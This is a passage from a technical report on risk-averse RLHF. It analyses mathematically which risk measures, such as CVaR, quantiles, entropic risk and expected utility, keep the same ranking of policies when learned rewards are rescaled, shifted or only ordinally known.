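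With money, though, multiplying every cost by 100 can mean two things. It can mean counting in cents instead of dollars, which changes nothing real, or deploying a robot whose accidents cost 100 times as much, in which case a cautious agency might want more than 100 times the deposit. This is one reason positive homogeneity is controversial. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, describes a broader class of convex risk measures that does not require it, and Cominetti and Torrico (2013), in *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing*, find it unnatural for travel times. For a learned reward, however, positive homogeneity is a requirement, because the data fit rewards of 0, 10 and 30 as well as rewards of 0, 1 and 3, so we cannot tell a change of unit from a real change in the stakes.

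Mean minus k standard deviations also survives both changes, because SD(a·R + b) = a·SD(R) for positive a. With k = 0.5, the gamble's value is 0.75 against 1, and after multiplication by 10 it is 7.5 against 10. Other measures of spread can replace the standard deviation. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine of them as penalties in reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to the reward changes none of the nine, and all grow in proportion to the reward except variance and semi-variance, which counts only deviations below the mean. Avoiding these two seems to sacrifice little, since variance-based penalties made training unstable in the experiments. Two of the other seven performed consistently well: the Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent draws, and the CVaR deviation, which is the mean minus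 CVaR.

A measure can pass the invariance test and still rank a policy below one that never earns more. With k = 1.5, the gamble's value is 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, which is below a sure reward of 0, although the gamble never earns less than 0. Cominetti and Torrico note that penalties on variance and on standard deviation can both cause this error, which they call a failure of monotonicity. It occurs because these penalties count unusually good outcomes as risk. The semi-standard deviation counts only outcomes below the mean, and Luo and colleagues cite a proof that combining it with the mean gives a coherent measure.

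Coherent risk measures satisfy translation invariance, positive homogeneity, monotonicity and subadditivity (merging two risks creates no additional risk). The first two properties ensure that their rankings survive a change of unit and zero point, but some measures that are not coherent also have these properties. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) lists value at risk, exponential utility and mean-variance as not coherent. Value at risk, which is the quantile, fails only subadditivity, so its rankings still survive. Exponential utility and mean-variance fail positive homogeneity, and their rankings can change with the unit.

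### Measures with a built-in unit

Variance grows with the square of the reward, so mean minus λ times variance becomes

a·E[R] + b − λ·a²·Var(R).

The shift b is the same for every policy and drops out of the comparison, but the scale factor a does not. With λ = 0.1, the gamble's value is 1.5 − 0.225 = 1.275, so it beats the sure 1. After multiplication by 10, its value is 15 − 22.5 = −7.5, and the sure 10 wins. The gamble wins only if a·λ is below 2/9, or about 0.22, so multiplying the rewards by 2.3 is enough to reverse the ranking. The value of −7.5 is also below that of a sure reward of 0, so the change of unit alone has created the failure of monotonicity described above.

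Variance equals half the average squared gap between two independent draws. Luo and colleagues describe how squaring enlarges gaps greater than 1 and shrinks those smaller than 1. If the scale's unit is arbitrary, so is the set of gaps greater than 1.

For entropic risk, the algebra gives

−(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θ(a·R + b))] = a · { −(1/(aθ)) · log E[exp(−aθR)] } + b.

The expression in braces is the entropic risk of the original rewards with aθ in place of θ. A shift therefore does not change the ranking, but multiplying the rewards by 10 affects the ranking just as multiplying θ by 10 would. With θ = 0.1, the gamble's value is about 1.39, so it beats the sure 1. After the rewards are multiplied by 10, its value is about 6.4 (0.64 in the old unit), so it loses to the sure 10. The ranking reverses when aθ is about 0.48.

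A relative of entropic risk avoids the problem. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists the entropic value at risk, or EVaR, as a coherent measure alongside CVaR. In terms of rewards, its formula is

max over θ > 0 of { −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θR)] − (1/θ) · log(1/α) }.

With EVaR, the user chooses a fraction α, as with CVaR, and the maximization determines θ. At α = 0.8, the gamble's EVaR is about 0.54, with the maximum near θ = 0.5. Multiplying the rewards by 10 moves the maximum to about θ = 0.05 and raises the EVaR to 5.4, so EVaR ranks the sure reward above the gamble in both cases.

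### Measures with a built-in zero

Logarithmic and power utilities survive a change of unit but not a change of zero point. If u(r) = log r, multiplying all rewards by a adds log a to every utility, and if u(r) = r^p, it multiplies every utility by a^p. Neither effect changes which policy has the higher expected utility. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, notes that no other utility functions have this invariance. He treats the logarithm as power 0 and includes negative powers, with a minus sign to keep the function increasing.

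Unlike rescaling, adding a constant to every reward can reverse a ranking under logarithmic or square-root utility. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so under logarithmic utility a sure 1 beats an even gamble between 0 and 3, and any other gamble with some chance of 0, however large the other prize. After adding 10 to each reward, the gamble between 10 and 13 has a certainty equivalent of √(10 × 13) ≈ 11.4, which beats the sure 11. Any shift of more than 1 reverses the ranking. With square-root utility, the original gamble has a certainty equivalent of 0.75, and any shift of more than 1/8 makes it beat the sure reward.

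Wakker gives an example of how strongly the choice of zero matters. A person whose utility has a power of 0.94 values an even chance of 200 or 400 at 299, which is 1 less than its mean. If both prizes are 100,000 higher, the same discount requires a power of −19. Money and length of life have natural candidates for the zero, such as ruin, the status quo or immediate death, and Wakker recommends choosing among them deliberately. A reward learned from comparisons has no such natural candidates. Its values are also often negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

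Utilities that treat losses differently from gains also depend on where zero is set. The function used earlier for the medical example, u(r) = r above zero and 3r below, gives the gamble an expected utility of 1.5, which is higher than the sure reward's 1. Subtracting 1 from all rewards turns the sure reward into 0 and the gamble into an even chance of −1 or 2. The gamble's expected utility is now (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5, which is lower than the sure reward's 0.

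Some objectives depend on both the unit and the zero. Majumdar and Pavone discuss chance constraints, which limit the probability that a cost exceeds a fixed threshold. The analogue for rewards is the probability of reaching a fixed level, say 2. The gamble reaches 2 half the time and the sure reward never does. If we double all rewards or add 1 to each, the sure reward always reaches 2 and the gamble still does so only half the time.

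Except in the last line, the results in the table are certainty equivalents in the original unit, to be compared with the sure reward of 1.

| Measure | Value of the gamble | Ranking survives a shift | Ranking survives a change of unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| Quantile, α = 0.2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 1.125 | yes | yes |
| Other weighted averages of quantiles | depends on the weights | yes | yes |
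| EVaR, α = 0.8 | 0.54 | yes | yes |
| Mean minus k standard deviations, k = 0.5 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| Mean minus λ times variance, λ = 0.1 | 1.275 | yes | no |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 1.39 | yes | no |
| Logarithmic utility | 0 | no | yes |
| Power utility, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Utility that triples losses | 1.5 | no | yes |
| Probability of reaching a reward of 2 | 0.5 (sure reward: 0) | no | no |

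### Expected utility leaves only the mean

None of the utility functions in the table keeps the ranking of policies the same under every change of unit and zero point. If a policy's value is E[u(R)], only a linear u does, and the objective is then expected reward.

The first step is to find the utilities that survive shifts. Cominetti and Torrico prove that only linear and exponential ones do, assuming no more than that u is continuous and strictly increasing. Earlier proofs, which they trace back to the actuary Hans Gerber, needed stronger assumptions. Set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because adding a constant to u changes no ranking. Consider a gamble that pays z with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let ε be its certainty equivalent, so that u(ε) = p·u(z). If rankings survive a shift by m, then ε + m must be the certainty equivalent of the shifted gamble:

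u(m + ε) = p·u(m + z) + (1 − p)·u(m).

Subtracting u(m) from both sides and replacing p by u(ε)/u(z) gives

u(z) · [u(m + ε) − u(m)] = u(ε) · [u(m + z) − u(m)].

Now let p shrink toward zero, so that ε does too. Dividing both sides by ε turns the first bracket into the slope u′(m) and turns u(ε) into the slope u′(0). (Cominetti and Torrico show that these slopes exist.) The unit of u is also free, so we can set u′(0) = 1, and the equation becomes

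u(m + z) = u(m) + u′(m)·u(z).

Swapping m and z leaves the left side unchanged, so it must leave the right side unchanged too. Therefore [1 − u′(m)]/u(m) has the same value, θ, for every m other than 0. Then u′ = 1 − θu, and the solutions are u(r) = r if θ = 0 and u(r) = (1 − exp(−θr))/θ otherwise. The second is exponential utility, whose certainty equivalent is entropic risk.

The second step uses the flip example, where exponential utility ranks the gamble higher than the sure 1 when aθ is below 0.48 and lower when aθ is above 0.48. So for any positive θ, some change of unit reverses the ranking. A similar example rules out negative θ, which describes risk-seeking, leaving only linear utility.

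For smooth utilities, a shorter argument uses Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt's coefficient of risk aversion, A(r) = −u″(r)/u′(r), which determines u except for its own unit and zero point. Invariance to shifts requires A to be constant, and invariance to multiplying rewards by any a > 0 requires a·A(a·r) = A(r). A constant satisfies the second condition for every a only if it is zero, which makes u a straight line.

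Developers who want a risk-averse objective on an interval scale therefore have to either give up expected utility with a fixed utility function u or find a way to set the unit or the zero point.

### Caution about probabilities instead of rewards

Outside expected utility, there is plenty of room. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, developed a theory in which caution affects the probabilities and leaves the payments as they are. If all rewards are nonnegative, the value of a policy is

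∫ h(P(R > t)) dt, for t from 0 upward,

where h is an increasing function with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. With h(p) = p, this is the expected reward. A cautious person has h(p) below p, which understates the chance of doing better than any given level t and so overstates the chance of doing worse. In the example, P(R > t) is one half for every t from 0 to 3, so the gamble's value is 3·h(½). With h(p) = p², this is 0.75, and the sure 1 wins. After multiplication by 10, the values are 7.5 and 10.

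Yaari's measures pass the test because they are weighted averages of quantiles. When h(p) = p², the value is the expected reward of the worse of two independent draws, since the chance that both exceed t is the square of the chance that one does. This value also equals the mean minus the Gini deviation, here 1.5 − 0.75.

The invariance follows from Yaari's main axiom, dual independence. Expected utility rests on the ordinary independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of probabilities. In Cominetti and Torrico's example, a driver who prefers road X to road Y should still prefer X when both lie beyond a bridge that may be closed, forcing a long detour, whatever the chance of closure. Yaari's axiom mixes payments instead. If someone prefers R₁ to R₂, they should also prefer c·R₁ + (1 − c)·R₃ to c·R₂ + (1 − c)·R₃ for any fraction c, provided that all three rewards rise and fall together, so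 that R₃ can't serve as a hedge. A constant reward d trivially meets this condition, and setting R₃ = d gives the original comparison with a new unit and zero point. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) states the resulting theorem that a preference satisfies Yaari's axioms if and only if some continuous, nondecreasing function of the probabilities represents it in the way shown above.

Economists have also combined the two theories, applying a utility u to the rewards and a function h to the probabilities. Cominetti and Torrico prove that this rank-dependent utility, like expected utility, survives a change of zero point only if u is linear or exponential. Only the linear u also survives a change of unit, and rank-dependent utility with a linear u is Yaari's theory.

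In *Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index*, Safra and Segal (1997) say that a person has constant risk aversion if adding the same constant to all outcomes of two distributions, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, never changes the person's preference between them. This is the invariance test for an interval scale, stated as a property of a person's tastes. They combine it with other known axioms to derive several specific theories. One is a version of the rank-dependent model, derived from axioms that don't mention the ranking of outcomes, and it leads to a generalization of the Gini index of inequality.

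Another is a form of disappointment aversion, in which outcomes below a gamble's own certainty equivalent count for more than their probability. If they count three times, the gamble's value is the weighted average (0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 0)/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.75, which is less than the sure reward of 1. Subtracting 1 from all rewards lowers the gamble's value to −0.25 and the sure reward to 0, so the sure reward is still preferred. The ranking stays the same because the reference point comes from the gamble and shifts with it, whereas the utility that tripled losses failed this test because its reference point stayed at zero. Safra and Segal obtain their version without assuming a reference point.

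Constant risk aversion is a strong assumption about people. Someone who has it and prefers an even chance of $0 or $3 to a sure $1 must also prefer an even chance of $0 or $3 million to a sure $1 million, and many people would not. The case for invariance in RLHF is that the data do not show whether a given set of rewards stands for small or large stakes, which is true even if people do not have constant risk aversion. A developer who wants a model to be more careful when more is at stake cannot make its caution depend on the size of the reward until something fixes that size.

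A measure that survives a change of unit and zero point can still reverse its ranking of two options when the same independent random amount is added to both. Cominetti and Torrico compare two routes whose travel times have means of 11 and 10 and variances of 1 and 5. Scored by mean plus standard deviation, where lower is better, the first route ranks ahead, with 12 against 12.24. If both routes then continue along the same stretch, with an independent travel time of mean 10 and variance 2, the scores become 22.73 and 22.65, and the second route ranks ahead. CVaR and quantiles can reverse in the same way. Within the rank-dependent family, the only measures that never do are the entropic ones, including the mean as a limiting case. Since entropic risk depends on the unit, the mean is the only member of the family whose rankings never reverse under either a change of unit or an added independent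 amount. The problem does not arise when a developer scores a single response, but it could if the objective added up rewards from several unrelated answers.

### Do the parameters carry units?

A defender of mean-variance or entropic risk can object that the flip example is unfair because λ and θ both have units of 1/reward. For θ, this is because θR must be a pure number to go into an exponential. Multiplying the rewards by 10 therefore requires dividing λ and θ by 10. With λ = 0.01, the rescaled gamble has a value of 15 − 2.25 = 12.75 against a sure 10, and both values are 10 times the originals. With θ = 0.01, the gamble has a value of 13.9, so both measures restore the original ranking.

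A coefficient of absolute risk aversion must be rescaled when the unit of the outcome changes, as agricultural economists learned from their own mistakes. Raskin and Cochran (1986), in *Interpretations and Transformations of Scale for the Pratt-Arrow Absolute Risk Aversion Coefficient*, explain that the coefficient is the fraction by which the value of an extra dollar falls with each added dollar of income, so its unit is 1/dollar. A coefficient of 0.0001 per US dollar becomes 0.0000667 per Australian dollar at an exchange rate of 1.5 Australian dollars per US dollar. Many studies had left the unit out. In the literature that Raskin and Cochran surveyed, the upper limit for people who were "almost risk neutral" ranged from 0.000001 to 0.005, for outcomes as different as the price of hogs and the annual income of a farm.

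Raskin and Cochran also show that omitting the conversion can change a ranking. Researchers had ranked ten ways of irrigating cotton in Arkansas by their returns per acre, using coefficients that described farmers' attitudes to the income of a whole farm. For coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.0004, one strategy came first. When Raskin and Cochran converted the returns to the scale of an average farm, that strategy dropped out of the top four, and one from outside the original top four came first.

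Raskin and Cochran also claimed that the coefficient does not depend on whether one measures total wealth or only changes in it. McCarl (1987), in a comment on their paper, showed that this holds only for linear and exponential utilities, the same two that survive shifts under Cominetti and Torrico's theorem. With a quadratic utility, for example, adding a constant to the outcome changes the coefficient.

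If λ ranges over all positive numbers, the family of objectives gives the same set of policy rankings in every unit. Changing the unit only changes which λ gives which ranking. So a developer who trains several policies with different values of λ and chooses among them by reading their outputs does not need to know the unit. Developers already do something similar with the KL coefficient β, which has the same unit as the reward.

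The reply does not give meaning to a stated value of the parameter. Without a scale, "λ = 0.1" is no more informative than "the temperature is 20", and a learned reward has no scale to name. A recommendation to use θ = 0.1 for medical advice would mean different degrees of caution with different reward models. A developer who replaces the reward model can keep the old degree of caution by scoring the same responses with both models. If the new rewards are *a* times the old ones plus a constant, dividing the new gaps between rewards by the old ones gives *a*, and λ should then be divided by *a*. However, this gives no reason for the original choice of λ.

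The Bradley–Terry model does supply a unit, because it conventionally sets the noise level to 1. But the size of that unit depends on how consistent the annotators are, and so does the meaning of λ. Suppose a developer hires new annotators who have the same preferences but are a third as noisy. The fitted rewards triple, so a choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3 becomes a choice between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 9. With λ still at 0.1, the gamble's value is now 4.5 − 2.025 = 2.475, so the objective switches from the gamble to the sure reward.

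Logarithmic and power utilities can be adapted in a similar way. Wakker gives the larger family (r + t)^p, in which t sets the position of the zero. Subtracting b from t offsets a shift of the rewards by b, so the family stays the same wherever the zero is, but no particular value of t is meaningful on its own. The power p has no unit, and neither do k, the function h or the fraction α. CVaR at α = 0.1 averages over the worst tenth of outcomes whatever the unit and zero of the reward.

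## Which risk measures survive when only the ranking of outcomes is known?

Error-free comparisons give only a ranking of the responses to a prompt, and applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards preserves that ranking. This allows many more transformations than a change of unit and zero point, so fewer risk measures rank policies the same way under all of them. We consider one prompt at a time so that a single function applies to all rewards.

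### Averages fail

Suppose policies X and Y each give four equally likely responses, with rewards 0, 3, 4 and 4 for X and 1, 1, 4 and 4 for Y. If people supplied only a ranking, we know only that 0 < 1 < 3 < 4. We can therefore lower the 3 to 1.5, or the 0 to −1000, and keep all the other rewards. Both changes are increasing transformations, and neither affects Y.

| Measure | Y | X | X with 3 changed to 1.5 | X with 0 changed to −1000 |
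|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.375 | −247.25 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −498.5 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of the worst half of the outcomes, which are 0 and 3 for X and 1 and 1 for Y. This gives X a CVaR of 1.5 and Y a CVaR of 1, so X ranks higher. An increasing transformation that lowers the 3 to 1.5 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged reduces X's CVaR to 0.75, so Y then ranks higher. CVaR rankings are therefore not preserved under every increasing transformation, although they are preserved under any change of unit and zero point.

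The comparison of expected rewards reverses too, from 2.75 against 2.5 to 2.375 against 2.5. A developer who has only a ranking therefore can't avoid the reversal by switching from CVaR to ordinary, risk-neutral RLHF. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) makes the same point about outcomes that have an order but no natural numbers, such as careers or letter grades. To apply expected utility, an analyst has to assign numbers to these outcomes, and the prediction then comes from those numbers instead of the ranking.

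If a policy could always give the top-ranked response, it would maximize expected reward under every increasing transformation, so the ranking alone would be enough to identify the best policy. But the KL penalty keeps a language model's probability spread over many responses, and the model may be unable to produce the best one reliably. The choice is then between imperfect policies like X and Y, where a better chance of a 3 comes with some chance of a 0. Unless one policy stochastically dominates the other (is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given reward level), some increasing transformation gives the first policy the higher expected reward and another gives the second policy the higher expected reward.

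### A lemma about rankings and formulas

We saw that a risk measure passes the invariance test for changes of unit and zero point if it changes exactly as a single reward does. If the measure gives a sure reward its own value, the converse also holds, and it holds for any increasing transformation.

Let ρ be a risk measure with ρ(c) = c for every sure reward c, and let φ be an increasing function. We say that φ preserves the ranking if ρ(R₁) ≤ ρ(R₂) always implies ρ(φ(R₁)) ≤ ρ(φ(R₂)). The lemma states that φ preserves the ranking if and only if

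ρ(φ(R)) = φ(ρ(R)) for every R.

When this equation holds, we say ρ commutes with φ, because applying φ before ρ gives the same result as applying ρ before φ.

For one direction, if ρ commutes with φ and ρ(R₁) ≤ ρ(R₂), then φ(ρ(R₁)) ≤ φ(ρ(R₂)) because φ is increasing. Since ρ and φ commute, this is the same as ρ(φ(R₁)) ≤ ρ(φ(R₂)).

Conversely, suppose φ preserves the ranking, and let c = ρ(R). Since ρ(c) = c, the sure reward c ties with R. This means each is at least as good as the other, and φ preserves both comparisons, so φ(R) ties with the sure reward φ(c). Therefore ρ(φ(R)) = ρ(φ(c)) = φ(c) = φ(ρ(R)). Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, use this step to turn a statement about preferences into one about formulas.

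The lemma shows at once how little expected reward tolerates. To commute with φ, it must give an even chance of φ(a) or φ(b) the value φ((a + b)/2), so

[φ(a) + φ(b)]/2 = φ((a + b)/2) for all a and b.

An increasing function with this property is a straight line, so expected reward tolerates changes of unit and zero point and nothing else.

The result requires a risk measure to give each sure reward its own value. Without this condition, a measure can keep the same ranking of policies when rewards are transformed, yet not commute with the transformation. For example, the standard deviation gives every sure reward the value 0. Adding 5 to all rewards never changes which of two policies has the larger standard deviation, but the standard deviation stays the same instead of rising by 5. Expected utility also breaks the condition, but its certainty equivalent satisfies it and ranks policies the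 same way.

### Why only quantiles are left

By the lemma, a measure that is safe for ordinal data has to commute with every strictly increasing function. Quantiles do, because such a function changes the rewards but not their order, and under fairly weak conditions they are the only measures that do.

Bellini and Peri (2022), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, restate the theorem that Christopher Chambers published in 2009. It concerns measures on distributions with bounded outcomes and has three conditions:

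- The measure commutes with every continuous, strictly increasing function that maps the real line onto itself.
- It is monotone, so a stochastically dominant policy never gets a lower value.
- It is semicontinuous, which limits how its value can jump when the distribution changes slightly.

Every measure that satisfies all three conditions is a quantile. The restriction to continuous functions loses no generality for language models, because a model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, and any order-preserving change to finitely many rewards extends to a continuous increasing function.

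The first condition is not enough without the others. The mode, or most probable reward (the lowest one in a tie), commutes with every strictly increasing function but violates monotonicity. Suppose a policy earns 0 with probability 40% and 1 with probability 60%, so its mode is 1. If half of the 1s improve to 2, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the mode falls to 0 even though the policy improved.

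Fadina and colleagues drop monotonicity and semicontinuity but strengthen the first condition. Their measures must also commute with continuous functions that have flat stretches, which can give two different rewards the same value. The mode fails this test, since merging the 1s and 2s in the example moves it from 0 back to 1. Fadina and colleagues prove that a measure that depends only on the distribution commutes with all these functions if and only if it is a quantile. Monotonicity then follows. Their condition is stronger than a ranking requires, because a transformation that merges a better response with a worse one no longer fits the data.

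The proof has two main steps. The first shows that the value of a gamble must be one of its outcomes. Suppose a measure assigns the value 1.5 to a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 3. Let φ(z) = z²/3 between 0 and 3, and let φ leave all other numbers unchanged. This function is increasing and maps 0 to 0 and 3 to 3, so applying it leaves the gamble unchanged. A measure that commutes with φ must then satisfy 1.5 = φ(1.5), but φ(1.5) is 0.75. The same contradiction arises for any other value strictly between 0 and 3. This rules out expected reward, CVaR and every other measure that averages different outcomes.

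The second step shows that the measure always picks the outcome at the same position. Let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let p = ρ(U). If q(u) is the u-quantile of a reward R, then q(U) has the same distribution as R, which is how computers commonly generate random numbers of a given kind. If R has no gaps between its outcomes, q is continuous and increasing, so

ρ(R) = ρ(q(U)) = q(ρ(U)) = q(p).

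The value of R is therefore its p-quantile, with the same p for every R.

Distributions with separate outcomes, like X and Y, need a further argument. Monotonicity lets us squeeze such a distribution between two gapless ones whose p-quantiles are as close to its own as we like. This fails only if p falls exactly on the boundary between two outcomes. For an even chance of 0 or 3 and p = 0.5, both 0 and 3 qualify as the median, and semicontinuity determines which one is used. This report's definition uses the lower one.

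Fadina and colleagues also show that no risk measure ρ commutes with every increasing function if the functions can have both jumps and flat stretches. When the reward R is continuously distributed, a function that gives 1 to rewards of at least ρ(R) and 0 to the rest has the same output, with probability 1, as a function that gives 1 only to rewards above ρ(R). ρ should therefore give both transformed rewards the same value, but commuting would require 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

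Knowing a little more than the ranking may not widen the choice of risk measures. Chambers shows in *Quantiles and Medians* that his characterizations still hold if the measure has to commute only with increasing concave functions. So if developers knew only that the true reward was some increasing concave function of the fitted one, they would still be limited to quantiles. This is partly because a measure that commutes with an invertible function also commutes with its inverse, and the inverse of an increasing concave function is convex.

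### People who choose by quantiles

According to Rostek, Charles Manski was the first economist to study quantiles as a way of making decisions. In 1988, he examined how people who maximize a quantile of their utility respond to risk. Rostek later gave conditions on a person's choices that hold exactly when the person behaves this way. The central condition is that every option has a pivotal event, and that changing the outcomes of other events makes no difference as long as better outcomes stay at least as good as the pivotal one and worse outcomes stay no better. For a person who maximizes the median, policy X's pivotal event is the one that yields 3.

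An observer can infer from such choices which quantile the person uses and, except at the two extremes, what probabilities the person assigns to events. The choices determine the utility of outcomes only up to an increasing transformation, so asking such a person to choose between gambles would reveal no more about the gaps between outcomes than asking for a ranking. Gambles can measure those gaps, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, only for people whose choices depend on them.

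The fraction α sets the degree of caution. Rostek says that one distribution has more downside risk than another if, for some outcome x, the first is at least as likely as the second to end below each level up to x, and at least as likely to end above each level from x upward. By this definition, X has more downside risk than Y, with x = 1. Both Manski and Rostek find that lowering α makes a person at least as averse to downside risk as before. For α up to 0.25, the quantile of X is 0 and that of Y is 1, so Y ranks first. For α above 0.25 and up to 0.5, the quantiles are 3 and 1, so X ranks first. A developer can thus choose a degree of caution without knowing the size of the gaps between outcomes.

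Rostek uses an example based on American prescription-drug insurance to show how this kind of caution differs from ordinary risk aversion. If full insurance is available at a fair price, expected-utility theory predicts that everyone with a concave utility buys it. People who maximize a quantile insure only against losses that affect their own quantile, so all but the most cautious buy less than full cover and some buy none. Rostek warns that diversification has no value in the model and that the model is unsuitable where the spread of outcomes matters.

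### Quantiles that depend on a landmark

Between an interval scale and a bare ranking there are intermediate cases, in which people supply a ranking and also identify one or more special levels. Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, study measures that fit these cases. They replace the fixed fraction α by a function Λ that can change with the reward level, and define the value of R as

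the smallest z with P(R ≤ z) ≥ Λ(z).

(If no smallest z exists, they take the lower limit of all such z.) If Λ is constant, this is an ordinary quantile.

Suppose Λ is 0.05 below the reward of a vague answer and 0.5 from there upward. A policy's value is then its 5% quantile if at least 5% of its responses are worse than the vague answer, and its median otherwise. The first medical model from the start of this report gives a dangerous answer, with reward −4, in 10% of samples, so its value is −4. A model that always gives the vague answer has a value of 1 and ranks higher. If the first model gave the dangerous answer in only 4% of samples and the helpful one in 76%, its value would be 2, the reward of the helpful answer, and it would rank first.

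Bellini and Liebrich determine which strictly increasing functions each measure commutes with.

| Measure | Functions it commutes with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary quantile, worst outcome | all |
| Quantile with Λ constant except for jumps at a few levels | all that keep those levels in place |
| Expected reward | changes of unit and zero point |
| Entropic risk | shifts |
| Quantile with Λ always rising or always falling | only the one that changes nothing |

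Under mild conditions, a generalized quantile tolerates exactly the functions that leave Λ unchanged. A measure with one jump therefore needs only a ranking and one landmark. The landmark can be the reward of a particular response, such as the vague answer, rather than a fixed number, as long as developers recompute it whenever they change the scale. This lets developers set a separate limit on unacceptable responses without measuring any gaps.

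### The price is blindness to severity

As the medical example showed, a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. Lowering X's reward of 0 to −1000 leaves its median at 3, still above Y's, although a quarter of X's responses may now be catastrophic.

If people supply only a ranking and the second-worst response has a reward of 1, rewards of 0 and −1000 for the worst response fit the data equally well, since both are below 1. A measure fails the invariance test if its ranking of X and Y depends on which of these numbers the fitting procedure produces. So any measure that is safe for ordinal data must ignore the distance to the worst outcome.

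But quantiles also ignore information that a ranking contains. Suppose the response with reward 0 is rude, and people rank a second, dangerous response below it. If X gave the dangerous response instead of the rude one, every annotator would agree that X had become worse, but its median would still be 3. Bellini and Peri call this property locality, meaning that a risk measure's value does not change when probability moves only among outcomes above that value or only among outcomes below it.

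Chambers and Miller (2023), in *Multiple Adjusted Quantiles*, show that a similar insensitivity separates quantiles from the other measures that commute with every change of unit and zero point. If we sort the outcomes of X and Y from worst to best and take the better one at each position, we get 1, 3, 4 and 4. The median of this combination is 3, the same as that of X, so replacing X's 0 with Y's 1 has not raised the median. The combination's CVaR at α = 0.5, however, is 2, which is higher than X's 1.5 or Y's 1. Chambers and Miller prove that a lower semicontinuous measure is a quantile if it commutes with every change of unit and zero point and always gives such a combination the higher of its two components' values.

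One remedy is to lower α, since an α-quantile leaves out at most a fraction α of outcomes, or one response in a thousand at α = 0.001. But estimating such a low quantile takes many samples. A batch of 1,000 responses contains on average only one from the worst thousandth and has a 37% chance of containing none. Setting α to zero would mean judging each policy by its worst possible outcome. This doesn't work for language models, because they normally give every possible response some tiny probability, so all policies would have the same worst outcome.

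Another remedy is to compare policies by one quantile and break ties with a lower one. In the example with the rude and dangerous responses, the medians tie and the 10% quantiles favor the version with the rude response. Every strictly increasing transformation preserves this ranking. The lemma and the theorems do not cover this method because it does not give each policy a single number, and no sure reward ties with a gamble whose two quantiles differ. But the lower quantile matters only when the first quantiles are exactly equal, so even a small improvement in the median would outweigh any number of dangerous responses.

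### Learning from ranked outcomes

Several methods can optimize a quantile without numerical rewards. Filar in 1983 and Weng in 2011 and 2012 used linear programming for tasks where each step has only a ranked reward. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, instead rank the possible final states of a run from worst (g₁) to best (gₙ). They present what they believe is the first reinforcement learning algorithm for the quantile criterion.

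Their method restates a condition on the quantile as a condition on a probability. If we use the upper quantile, which takes the higher outcome when α falls exactly on a boundary, a policy's α-quantile is at least g if and only if the policy reaches g or better with probability at least 1 − α. For a fixed target g, the agent can therefore learn to maximize this probability by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for ending at g or better and 0 otherwise. The target can rise if the best achievable probability is at least 1 − α, and must fall otherwise. The algorithm adjusts the target during learning, but much more slowly than the agent's estimates change, so that the estimates have time to settle.

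Gilbert and Weng tested the algorithm on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, with 15 questions, three lifelines and the option of leaving with the money won so far. With α = 0.3, the target settled at the fourth-ranked end state, which the best policy reaches with probability of about 0.7. The actual success rate was slightly lower because the agent occasionally took random actions to explore.

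The test also shows that the objective does not distinguish mild failures from severe ones. Once the target is fixed, all end states below it earn 0. A contestant who would leave with less than the target therefore has no reason to keep that prize rather than gamble it on the next question. A language model trained this way would have no incentive to make its failures mild.

If the task's probabilities are known, the agent doesn't need trial and error. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, find the target by binary search, halving the range of candidates in each round, so 1,000 ranked outcomes take ten rounds. The best action can depend on what the agent has achieved so far, because an agent still short of the target should take risks that an agent already sure of it should avoid. In the paper's test on a random task with skewed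 rewards, the policy with the highest expected reward had only a low chance of a high reward, whereas the paper's policy maximized the reward it could secure with 90% probability.

In a task with several steps, a plan that is best at the start may not look best later. Suppose a run ends badly with probability 40% before the agent can do anything. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of an excellent outcome and a 30% chance of a bad one. At the start, planning to gamble gives a 58% total chance of a bad outcome, so the median is bad, while planning to take the sure option gives a middling median. But once the agent reaches the choice, the gamble's median is excellent. Both papers by Gilbert and Weng resolve this conflict by having the agent keep to its original plan. Fadina and colleagues mention that De Castro and Galvao have since developed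 a dynamic model of a rational quantile maximizer in economics. The conflict doesn't arise if we treat a language model's single response as one action, but it can in a conversation with several turns.

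## Are the published forms of risk-averse RLHF well defined?

Comparing responses to the same prompt x leaves an offset C(x) undetermined, so all the rewards for one prompt can shift relative to those for another. The tests so far applied the same transformation to every reward, so they did not cover these shifts. Some published methods rank responses to different prompts together, so their results can depend on the offsets.

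### An offset can reverse a ranking

Suppose two prompts are equally likely. Policy P earns 0 on the first and 3 on the second, and policy Q earns 1 on both. If we pool the outcomes from both prompts, the worst half of P's outcomes averages 0 and the worst half of Q's averages 1, so CVaR at α = 0.5 ranks Q higher. Now subtract 5 from every reward for the second prompt. This doesn't change any comparison between two responses to the same prompt, but P now earns 0 and −2, Q earns 1 and −4, and CVaR ranks P higher.

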